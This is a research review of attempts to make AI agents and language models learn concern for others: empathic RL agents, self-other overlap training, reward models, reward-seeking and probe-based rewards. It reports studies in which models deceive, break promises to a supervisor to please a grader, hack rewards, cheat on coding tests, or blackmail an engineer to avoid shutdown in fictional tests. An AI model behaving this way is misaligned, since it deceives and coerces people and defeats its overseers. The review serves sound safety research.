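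But the programmers supplied the change of viewpoint by writing code that finds the cat and works out what the robot would see from the cat's position, even when the robot can't see the cat. An animal has to learn this link between another's situation and its own, so the experiment shows what happens once the link exists but not how it could form. Bussmann and colleagues accept that the step is hand-coded and hope that a learned model of the world could replace it. They also considered only one other agent and assumed it would value the same things as the robot. That assumption can fail, since a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which a cat would not enjoy.

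*EMOTE*, a 2024 paper by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, addressed this last problem by training a network to translate the other agent's situation. The network changes that situation only as much as needed for the learner's own best move in it to match what the other agent did. If the learner collects red pellets and the other agent collects green ones, green pellets should become red in the translation. But the learner still has direct access to what the other agent observes and does, and a fixed setting determines how much the other agent's reward counts.

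*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) suggests an even simpler swap for chatbots, exchanging the names on the messages in a conversation. Hewson did not test the proposal and accepts that the model would attribute its own preferences to other people.

### Seeing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, compared agents that could see another agent's need with agents whose own state changed because of it. Their agents are homeostatic, meaning they earn reward by bringing an internal state, here energy, closer to a target. The reward is proportional to the decrease in the drive, D, which is the distance from the target.

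In the simplest task, one agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low unless it eats. The researchers trained possessors under four conditions.

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Drive includes the partner's | Learned to share |
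|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive was D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner. Possessors in the affective condition passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those in the full condition passed it more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

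Seeing the partner's energy made no difference because it doesn't change the drive the possessor can expect from eating or passing the food. High energy gives a drive of 0.05 and low energy a drive of 3.00. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Without coupling, the possessor's drive will be 0.05 if it eats and 0.35 on average if it passes the food, because it might become hungry. With coupling, the figures are 1.55 and 0.37, so passing is better because it leads to a lower drive.

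The result for the cognitive condition therefore follows from how the researchers defined the reward and isn't a discovery about empathy. Helping could prolong an episode, because an episode ended if the partner stayed low for ten steps. But apart from discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the overall fall in drive, so a longer episode alone gave the possessor no selfish reason to help.

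Another task was potentially more informative because both agents could move around a field and either might need help. An agent with very low energy could not move until its partner fed it. Again, only coupled agents learned to help. But accidents that disabled an agent happened only while both could move, so an uncoupled agent was safer with a disabled partner.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a small hand-written controller that plans ahead using only its own predicted state. In a corridor task, coupled agents fetched food and carried it to the partner. They stopped helping when Sanyal removed the coupling or gave it the wrong energy reading for the partner, so helping depended on accurate information about the partner's need. When staying alive took more energy, none of the coupling strengths Sanyal tried led to a rescue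 in time. Sanyal acknowledges that, without coupling, information about the partner could not influence the controller's score.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports a simulation that may look like an exception. An agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move more, without any explicit goal of helping. But this happened when the agent's representation included the pet's states, which may be another way of coupling the two.

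### Learning to read a partner from oneself

In the 2024 experiments, the simulator gave the possessor the partner's exact energy level. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the possessor had to estimate this level. A fixed, randomly generated network turned each agent's energy into an "expression", a list of five numbers that the other agent could observe. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the decoder to the partner's expressions.

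This is close to Byrnes's proposal that a predictor learns from a person's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. It also resembles the suggestion that rats learn what a squeal means by hearing themselves squeal. The decoder never trains on the partner, so it cannot unlearn its response.

In a task where the possessor had to carry food along a row of squares, fully coupled pairs with a trained decoder survived an average of 2,812 steps when the possessor also saw the decoded energy. With an untrained decoder, they survived an average of 1,182 steps. Without coupling, pairs survived about 300 to 370 steps whether or not the decoder was trained. Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help. Perhaps its output still changed when the partner ate, which could sometimes have made feeding the partner rewarding.

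The learned decoder works because both agents express energy in exactly the same way. The possessor also receives the partner's expression through a separate input, so it doesn't have to find the partner in a scene. The researchers themselves added the partner's drive to the possessor's own. The experiment therefore supports the step in Byrnes's account where one agent reads another's state, but it doesn't test how an agent detects another individual or where the motivation to help comes from.

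### Pushing self and other together

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make a network process itself and others more similarly. They ran the network on two matching inputs, one about itself and one about someone else, and trained it to reduce the average squared difference between the internal activity each input produced. They hoped that this would also reduce deception, which depends on treating another's interests differently from one's own.

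The researchers first trained a small agent to deceive. It could observe which of two landmarks was the goal, and it earned extra reward when a second agent, which couldn't, approached the fake one. For the "self" input, they used observations from moments when the second agent was out of view. For the "other" input, they edited those observations to put the second agent in view. They also penalised large changes in the first agent's movements, so that it wouldn't lose its skills. After 10,000 more episodes, it moved much more like an agent trained with no incentive to deceive, even though deception still earned extra reward.

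The agent may have appeared honest because it learned to ignore the second agent, rather than because of empathy. The two inputs differed only in whether the second agent was visible, so the training could have had this effect. An agent that ignores its follower goes straight to the goal, which looks honest. The experiment also doesn't show whether the honesty would last if the agent kept earning reward for deception after the overlap training stopped.

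The team then tested three language models with 7 to 78 billion adjustable weights. In the main test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and a burglar called Bob asks which room it is in. Recommending the room with a cheap object counts as deception. The team trained each model on prompts about which room it would suggest to itself or to Bob. Two further scenarios tested whether the effect carried over.

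| Deceptive answers, before and after | Mistral, 7 billion | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Escape room | 98.8% → 59.2% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0.5% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% → 99.7% | 100% → 0% | 99.6% → 0% |

Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training slightly lowered the two larger models' scores on a general test of ability. The training's effect on honesty carried over well in those models but poorly in Mistral, the smallest.

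The drops are large, but they don't show that the models came to care about Bob. A model looking for the expensive object would suggest to itself the room that contains the object. If training makes the model process "suggest a room to Bob" the same way it processes suggesting one to itself, it will name that room to Bob too. This answer is honest but not necessarily kind, since it tells a burglar where the valuables are.

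A broader objection is that a useful assistant must distinguish itself from others. If someone wants coffee, a robot should bring that person a coffee rather than want one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still say where Bob believed an object was, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent in two models and fell to 95 percent in the third. But the test covered only Bob's beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a model confuses his wants with its own. Critics also suspect that a more capable system would recognise that it isn't the other person, and might then abandon habits that depended on the overlap.

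The team planned to test models trained to hide their intentions, and to use the labels "user" and "assistant" in place of Bob and "you". Neither these tests nor an independent replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, asked whether overlap can develop without a training term for it. In a simple cooperative game, small networks came to use shared activity for their own distress and a partner's when they had limited capacity and the game linked the two players. This fits Millidge's argument that shared features save storage. But Wyrick trained the networks on examples of correct moves, so they didn't have to discover a reason to help.

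### Artificial fish with no social reward

None of these experiments shows whether social behaviour needs a social reward. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) tested this in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* by raising simulated fish in virtual tanks. Each fish had a forward-facing camera, a randomly initialised neural network and a reward for curiosity. A second network was trained to make predictions from what the fish saw, and the fish earned more reward when those predictions were worse.

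Fish raised together came to swim in groups. By the end of training, they were attracted to each other at least as strongly as adult zebrafish are. This happened with all four versions of the curiosity reward. The researchers think this is because other fish are the least predictable things in a young fish's surroundings, so keeping them in view brings the most reward.

The team then raised four simulated orange fish in one tank and four blue ones in another. Given a choice between two shoals, most spent nearly all their time with the familiar colour. Real zebrafish in a similar experiment spent about 62 percent of their time with the familiar colour. Simulated fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and simulated fish with a curiosity reward a thousand times weaker showed a weaker preference than the original fish.

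The researchers turned off learning before the test, to imitate the end of a critical period in animals. The curiosity reward could no longer change the fish's behaviour, so they followed habits that had brought reward among their tank-mates. If they had kept learning, they might have become more interested in the strangers, because fish of an unfamiliar colour should be harder to predict.

The experiment shows that grouping and a preference for familiar companions don't require a social reward, but not that concern for others can arise in the same way. A sick fish that stopped moving would probably become easier to predict, so curiosity would give the others less reason to stay near it.

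### Which steps came from the programmers

| System | Identifying the other | Reading its state | Making that state matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic DQN | Built in | Swap built in, values learned | Built in |
| EMOTE | Built in | Learned from the other's actions | Built in |
| Coupled agents, 2024 | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Coupled agents, 2025 | Built in | Learned from the agent's own expressions | Built in |
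| Overlap in small agents | Built in | No separate step | Built in, through the training term |
| Overlap in language models | Learned, but researchers chose the prompts | No separate step | Built in, through the training term |
| Artificial fish | Learned from the camera image | Not needed | No response to need |

Empathic DQN and the coupled agents provide little evidence about learners that have to learn their concept of another agent, because the programmer chose how they receive the other agent's position or energy. If another network stored that information somewhere else, the programmer would have to find it again. The 2025 decoder is more relevant, since it could in principle learn from whatever code an agent uses for its own state. It would still need a way to tell which expression belongs to someone else.

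The language models did learn their concept of other people, from text. Overlap training can act on that concept without anyone locating it, because the words "you" and "Bob" activate the relevant parts of the network. This might work in models with quite different internal layouts, but researchers must already know which inputs refer to whom. Nobody supplied that information for the fish, and they are the best evidence here that a general reward can attach to a learned concept of others. However, they may have learned only to follow moving shapes of a certain colour.

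A better test would combine the fish's cameras with the 2025 agents' energy and expressions. The only built-in social cue would be a crude one, such as movement, that would briefly let the decoder respond to whatever the agent was looking at. Researchers could then see whether the agent learned to feed a hungry companion rather than anything that moved, and repeat the experiment with a different kind of network.

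## Language models: what preference training rewards

The simulated fish had to learn about each other from a camera. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it about people and their feelings, before anyone rewards it. Its developers therefore don't have to wait for a concept of distress to form, but they can't easily tell which of the model's many concepts their reward will strengthen.

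### From comparisons to a score

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a list of numbers and pass the lists through many layers. In each layer, the model adds information from earlier pieces to each piece's list and then processes the result. After the last layer, the list for the last piece is the final internal state, and the model uses weighted sums of its numbers to compute a probability for each possible next piece.

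Preference training usually starts with comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then take a copy of the language model and replace its last step with a single weighted sum, so that it gives each answer a score, r, instead of predicting the next word. This copy is the reward model. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

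where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the gap between the scores into the probability of choosing the first answer. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 2 for the preferred answer lowers it to 0.13. If training changes only the weights in the final sum, each comparison changes them by

Δw = α(1 − σ(r_preferred − r_rejected))(x_preferred − x_rejected)

This resembles the rule in the spider example, but it depends on the difference between two answers' scores and has no fixed target for either one.

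Suppose a distressed user writes that they failed an exam and that the marking was unfair. One answer comforts the user, agrees that the marking was unfair and is 300 words long. The other does neither and is 100 words long. The features are comfort, agreement and length in hundreds of words, so the first answer is (1, 1, 3) and the second is (0, 0, 1). A rater prefers the first. If the weights start at zero and α is 0.5, they become 0.25 for comfort, 0.25 for agreement and 0.5 for length.

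The reward model then scores two new answers. One comforts the user in 100 words without agreeing about the marking, and the other agrees at length in a cold tone.

| Training so far | Weights (comfort, agreement, length) | Short comfort | Long, cold agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| A rater also prefers short comfort to long agreement | (0.62, −0.12, −0.23) | 0.38 | −0.81 |

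Even if the rater cared only about comfort, the cold answer scores higher after training on one comparison. Adding a second comparison that separates the features reverses the result, much as a few misplaced coins did in CoinRun. If training kept alternating between the two comparisons, the weight on comfort would keep growing and the other two weights would approach zero.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how much the score counts. Suppose β is 1 and comforting answers score 2 points more than others. A model that comforted users 20 percent of the time before training will do so about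 65 percent of the time afterwards, while one that started at 1 percent will reach about 7 percent.

### The same comparisons, different starting models

A reward model begins as a copy of a language model, so it starts with that model's features. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects what it scores highly. They compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, using each to score single-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

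Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love". Psychologists group the achievement words under agency and the relationship words under communion. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, and they reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama group.

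These ten models had not all been trained the same way, so the team trained its own from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same comparisons, settings and loss for both. On one set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that about 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap. But after that many comparisons, a reward model built on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, still differed from both of the others. Another team's reward models, also built on Llama and Gemma, still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

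The same signal can therefore favour different concepts in different learners. The comparisons probably contained little information about whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward models kept the ranking they started with. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models' word probabilities, before any reward training.

They changed the whole base model, however, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining text. Llama and Gemma are both transformers, but they also differ in size and vocabulary. The team plausibly attributes the bias to pretraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that text alone can have this kind of effect. Models trained on different documents about how an AI system should behave could adopt different values after identical alignment training.

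To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train two very different kinds of network on the same text and then on the same comparisons. They would need several copies of each, as with the maze agents. It would also help to test more than single words, because a reward model that ranks "love" first only shows that it scores that word highest as an answer, not that it cares about anyone.

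### Traits that rise along with the reward

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same message, and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average. When an answer scores above average because of one feature, training can also make its other features more likely.

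In a simplified example, a model has ten equally likely answers to the distressed user. Five are comforting, and four of those also agree with the user about the marking. Only one of the other five agrees. The reward depends only on whether an answer is comforting. If training doubles the probability of each comforting answer relative to the rest, the total probability of comforting answers rises from 50 to 67 percent. The total probability of answers that agree with the user also rises, from 50 to 60 percent, although agreement was not rewarded.

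*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In a small simulated learner, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

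What a model already does therefore matters as much as what earns reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour's strength grows with each batch of training in proportion to

p × A

where p is the share of answers that display the behaviour and A is how far their average score exceeds the group's. A behaviour with twice the advantage but a tenth of the frequency starts out growing at a fifth of the speed. The report found that using both numbers gave better predictions of how behaviours would change than using their initial frequency alone.

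A brain could have the same bias. An infant who never looks at faces will have few chances to learn from the rewards that come with them. But an innate circuit can make an animal look, as CONSPEC does in newborns. GRPO has no equivalent and strengthens only responses the model happens to sample.

### When the learned concept is the grader

Language models learn from text about AI training, including text about the graders that automatically score a model's work. A model could therefore come to aim for whatever it expects a grader to score highly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Alex Meinke of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that earned reward by spinning in circles. The agent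 was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might avoid cheating on a coding task because a grader would probably detect it, and so be seeking reward while doing exactly what its designers wanted.

Good behaviour alone therefore can't reveal a reward-seeker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead trained two copies of a model on made-up documents to change what each believed about the grader. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

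The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. To check whether the later version had only become better at applying what it learned from documents, the team also used documents that set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leaders. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' response to those documents changed comparatively little during training, while their tendency to side with the grader rose. This makes it more likely that the grader itself had gained influence.

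Some of the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In one example the team picked, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request indicated that the grader would reward an even one. The late version gave an even number. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 points.

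The concept of a grader is an unusually clear example of an abstract learned concept becoming linked to a reward signal. The model already had the concept, and acting on it earned reward in many different tasks. Nobody built in a detector for graders, and no simple sensory cue, such as a red spot, marked them. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

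In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models were much quicker than Qwen 3 models to extend cheating from one coding problem to others. The model families differ in both training and design, so these results don't show what makes a model susceptible.

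### Why more variety could help reward-seeking

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position taught agents to go for the coin. The same remedy may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly infers what the grader rewards will score well on every new task too. Variety could make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

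The rule that growth is proportional to p × A shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own useful habit, which appears in 20 percent of answers to that kind and doesn't help with any other. Reward-seeking appears in only 1 percent of answers, but it helps equally with every kind. With one kind of task, the habit initially grows 20 times as fast as reward-seeking. With 20 kinds, each habit gets a twentieth of the training, so it grows at the same rate as reward-seeking. With 100 kinds, reward-seeking grows five times as fast as any one habit. If reward-seeking started at 0.1 percent, it would take 200 kinds of task for it to grow as fast as a habit.

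*Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, found a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking came to dominate, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. These calculations are simplified and assume that thinking about the grader helps as much as a skill suited to the task. Honesty would have the same advantage if it earned reward everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward is only one of several things such a model might pursue.

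### Teaching the reasons

The best evidence that intended values can spread comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test where they were about to be shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this kind of behaviour by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

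Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so it was never in danger and had no chance to blackmail anyone. The model trained on this set also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test. The answers mattered more than the subject. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19 percent.

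The learning rule suggests a possible explanation. If a model trains only on refusals to blackmail, many features predict the right answer, including some that merely mark the situation as a test. An answer that explains why coercion is wrong also activates the concept of coercion, so training can strengthen that concept's influence on the model's behavior. The concept is present even in situations that look nothing like the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't have a complete explanation.

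In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Most of these methods trained the model on text rather than rewarding its own answers, so their results are only indirect evidence of what a reward signal does. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. The values may also belong partly to a character, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, and models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

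Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but Lindsey leads research on the internals of these models. The judgement is compatible with Kutasov's results, in which the obvious method generalised poorly and comparing many datasets led to better ones.

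Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed too. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker effects on other models. They suspect their data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement. As with Christian's reward models, the effects of the same training varied with the starting model, and nobody has shown how much of that variation is due to architecture.

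### A concept that already has a name

An infant can't be told that crying means distress, so on Byrnes's account it has to learn to recognise distress with the help of crude detectors and its own feelings. A language model has already learned how the word "distress" relates to crying, bad news and requests for help. Developers can use the word in instructions to raters or in a constitution, and the model will connect it to cases they never listed. Turner's engineers, who wanted an AI system to value trees, could now at least use the word "trees" in the same way.

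A concept can be easy to name without being motivating. During pretraining, a model needs a concept of distress to predict what either a friend or a bully will write to someone who is upset. Neither prediction makes distress good or bad for the model.

Ordinary preference training may not add the missing value. Both answers in a comparison follow the same message, so a feature that represents the user's distress is equally active in both. In the update rule, x_preferred − x_rejected is zero for that feature, so its weight doesn't change. The reward model can learn that comforting words score well when someone is upset, because its earlier layers can combine the features for distress and comforting words, but it gets no signal that the distress itself is bad.

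Preference training could give a user's distress a negative weight if the reward depended on what happened to the user next. Developers could compare whole conversations and reward those in which the user ended up less distressed, so distress would differ between the two conversations. The model might still learn to get users to say they felt better, or to steer them away from mentioning their problems, since either would earn the same reward.

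Højmark and colleagues' method could show whether a model comforts people only to get a good grade. Researchers could train one copy of the model on documents that describe graders as rewarding comfort and another on documents that describe them as penalising it. If the second copy stopped comforting distressed users, its kindness depended on the grader. If it continued, it might care about the users or might be repeating a habit. Researchers could also have the model choose between a soothing reply and an action that would solve the user's problem but make the conversation less pleasant.

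## Reading a concept inside a network and rewarding it

Preference training scores a finished answer, and developers have little control over which of the model's concepts that score strengthens. If they can find the right concept inside the network, they can instead measure how active it is and use that measurement as the reward.

### How a probe finds a direction

The usual tool for reading a concept inside a network is a probe, or small classifier. For example, a language model with only two units might read four texts that people have labelled as about distress or not. A tearful message from a friend produces the activity (1, 0), a formal letter about a death (1, 1), a tax form (0, 1) and a message about lunch (0, 0). The average activity is (1, 0.5) for the two texts about distress and (0, 0.5) for the other two. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1, 0), which is the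 network's direction for distress.

If w is that direction and x is the activity for a new text, the probe's reading is w·x, the same weighted sum as in the spider example. Real networks have thousands of units. Researchers often fit the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts w and a constant b until σ(w·x + b) matches the labels. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. A reward model also ends in a weighted sum, but training it usually also changes the layers underneath.

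A developer could turn the distress reading into a reward by comparing its value on the user's messages before and after the model's answer. If the reading fell from 1 to 0.2, the model would receive a reward of 0.8.

A probe can show that a network contains information about distress, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding the distress direction to the network's activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

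### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral text.

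The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the team raised only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers. The user wasn't afraid, so the direction was responding to the danger. This shows some understanding of the situation, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to reward the model for making users less afraid.

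A developer would also need to know whose emotion a probe was measuring. The team found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. The two directions for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Each set applies to the user or to Claude depending on who is speaking. If a developer rewarded low readings on the current speaker's "sad" direction throughout a conversation, Claude could earn reward just by sounding cheerful.

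These directions influence what the model chooses. The researchers asked Claude to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. The more an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). Steering with that direction raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. In other tests, the "loving" direction became more active as Claude was about to answer, whatever emotion the user had expressed. The researchers stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything.

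One of their probes shows how a readout can pass a test and still be unsuitable as a reward. They trained it to identify a character's underlying emotion even when the character didn't express it. On dialogues not used in training, it picked the right one of 15 emotions 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 percent by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little discernible emotional content.

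Other models contain similar directions. In Claude, the main axis of variation among the emotions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Google's Gemma trained only to predict text. Much of the pattern was already present in the fixed list of numbers the model assigns to each piece of text before processing it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. So the directions seem to come mainly from learning to predict human writing.

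### A "reward subsystem" for correct answers

Some researchers have looked for units that already carry something like a reward signal. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's internal state, before it began to answer, whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well when it used less than 1 percent of the units, which they call "value neurons". They also describe "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks sudden changes in the chance of success, as when the model finds a key step or makes a mistake.

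In one 7-billion-weight model, Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1 percent of value neurons in one early layer at a time. Averaged over four such layers, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent. Silencing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. In the one layer where they also tested recall of facts, silencing value neurons had little effect on recall. But the selected value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually high activity, so silencing them could be harmful for other reasons. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

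Despite the names, the reward here is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value neurons therefore resemble the critic in a game-playing agent, which predicts success at whatever the task is. They don't give a developer a ready-made signal that another person's suffering is bad.

### Goodfire's experiment with truthfulness

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tested probes as a source of reward at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. They wanted Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion weights, to make fewer false claims. Checking claims takes a lot of work because a grader has to search the web for each one. But the model's activity contains information about which claims are doubtful, and a probe can read it with little computation.

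The team first had Gemma answer questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, picked out the checkable claims and searched the web to label each as supported or not. The team trained one probe to locate claims from Gemma's activity and a second to estimate whether each was false. Both probes could combine information from many words, so they were more complex than a single weighted sum.

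When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose to keep, withdraw or correct it, and then write a suitable response. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's judgements of such responses, estimated whether a withdrawal or correction had succeeded. The team multiplied this estimate by scores for clarity and relevance to get the reward. Throughout the 360 training steps, the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed responses from the model being trained.

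The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model, but only part of the reduction came from a lasting change in the model.

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10% |
| Seeing its own corrections makes it more careful in the rest of the answer | 35% |
| It corrects or withdraws flagged claims | 13% |

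The 58 percent reduction also depends on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. The total reduction was 31 percent when the system did not insert corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. The original model, with no reward training, achieved a comparable reduction when it had the monitoring probes and inserted corrections. In the final system, the probes caught 56 percent of false claims. Of the claims they caught, the model corrected 22 percent, withdrew 36 percent and mishandled 42 percent.

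Still, the 10 percent change appears to be real. The trained model made about 63.4 checkable claims per answer, down from 63.6, so it hadn't just become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests were similar, though it lost two points on one test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time. But Gemini also supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the model could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation revealing them. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

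Computing rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. The probes also worked better than having Gemma grade its own responses. When the team generated 256 responses to each false claim and picked one, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's written scores. Gemma's activity therefore contained information that was missing from its explicit judgements.

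Training a model on a readout can make that readout less reliable. In this experiment, the reward probes were about equally good for selecting responses whether they were applied to the original model or the trained one. The team checked this in only one training run and says further training could change the result.

### How these probes differ from a brain's predictor

| | Byrnes's predictor | Goodfire's reward probes |
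|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Innate signals, such as pain or arousal | Gemini's judgements |
| When it learns | Throughout life, unless innate circuitry pauses it | Before the reward training, then never again |
| What it reads | The animal's current thoughts | The original model's activity as it processes a written response |
| What it can trigger | Reflexes, shifts of attention and reward | A number that changes the trained model's weights |

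Goodfire's choice of what to read is safer in some ways but more limited. On Byrnes's account, a thought about a distant friend's suffering can feel bad immediately, even if the person does nothing. Goodfire's reward probes never read the activations of the model being trained, so that model is rewarded only for what it writes. It could learn to write accurate corrections without coming to value accuracy.

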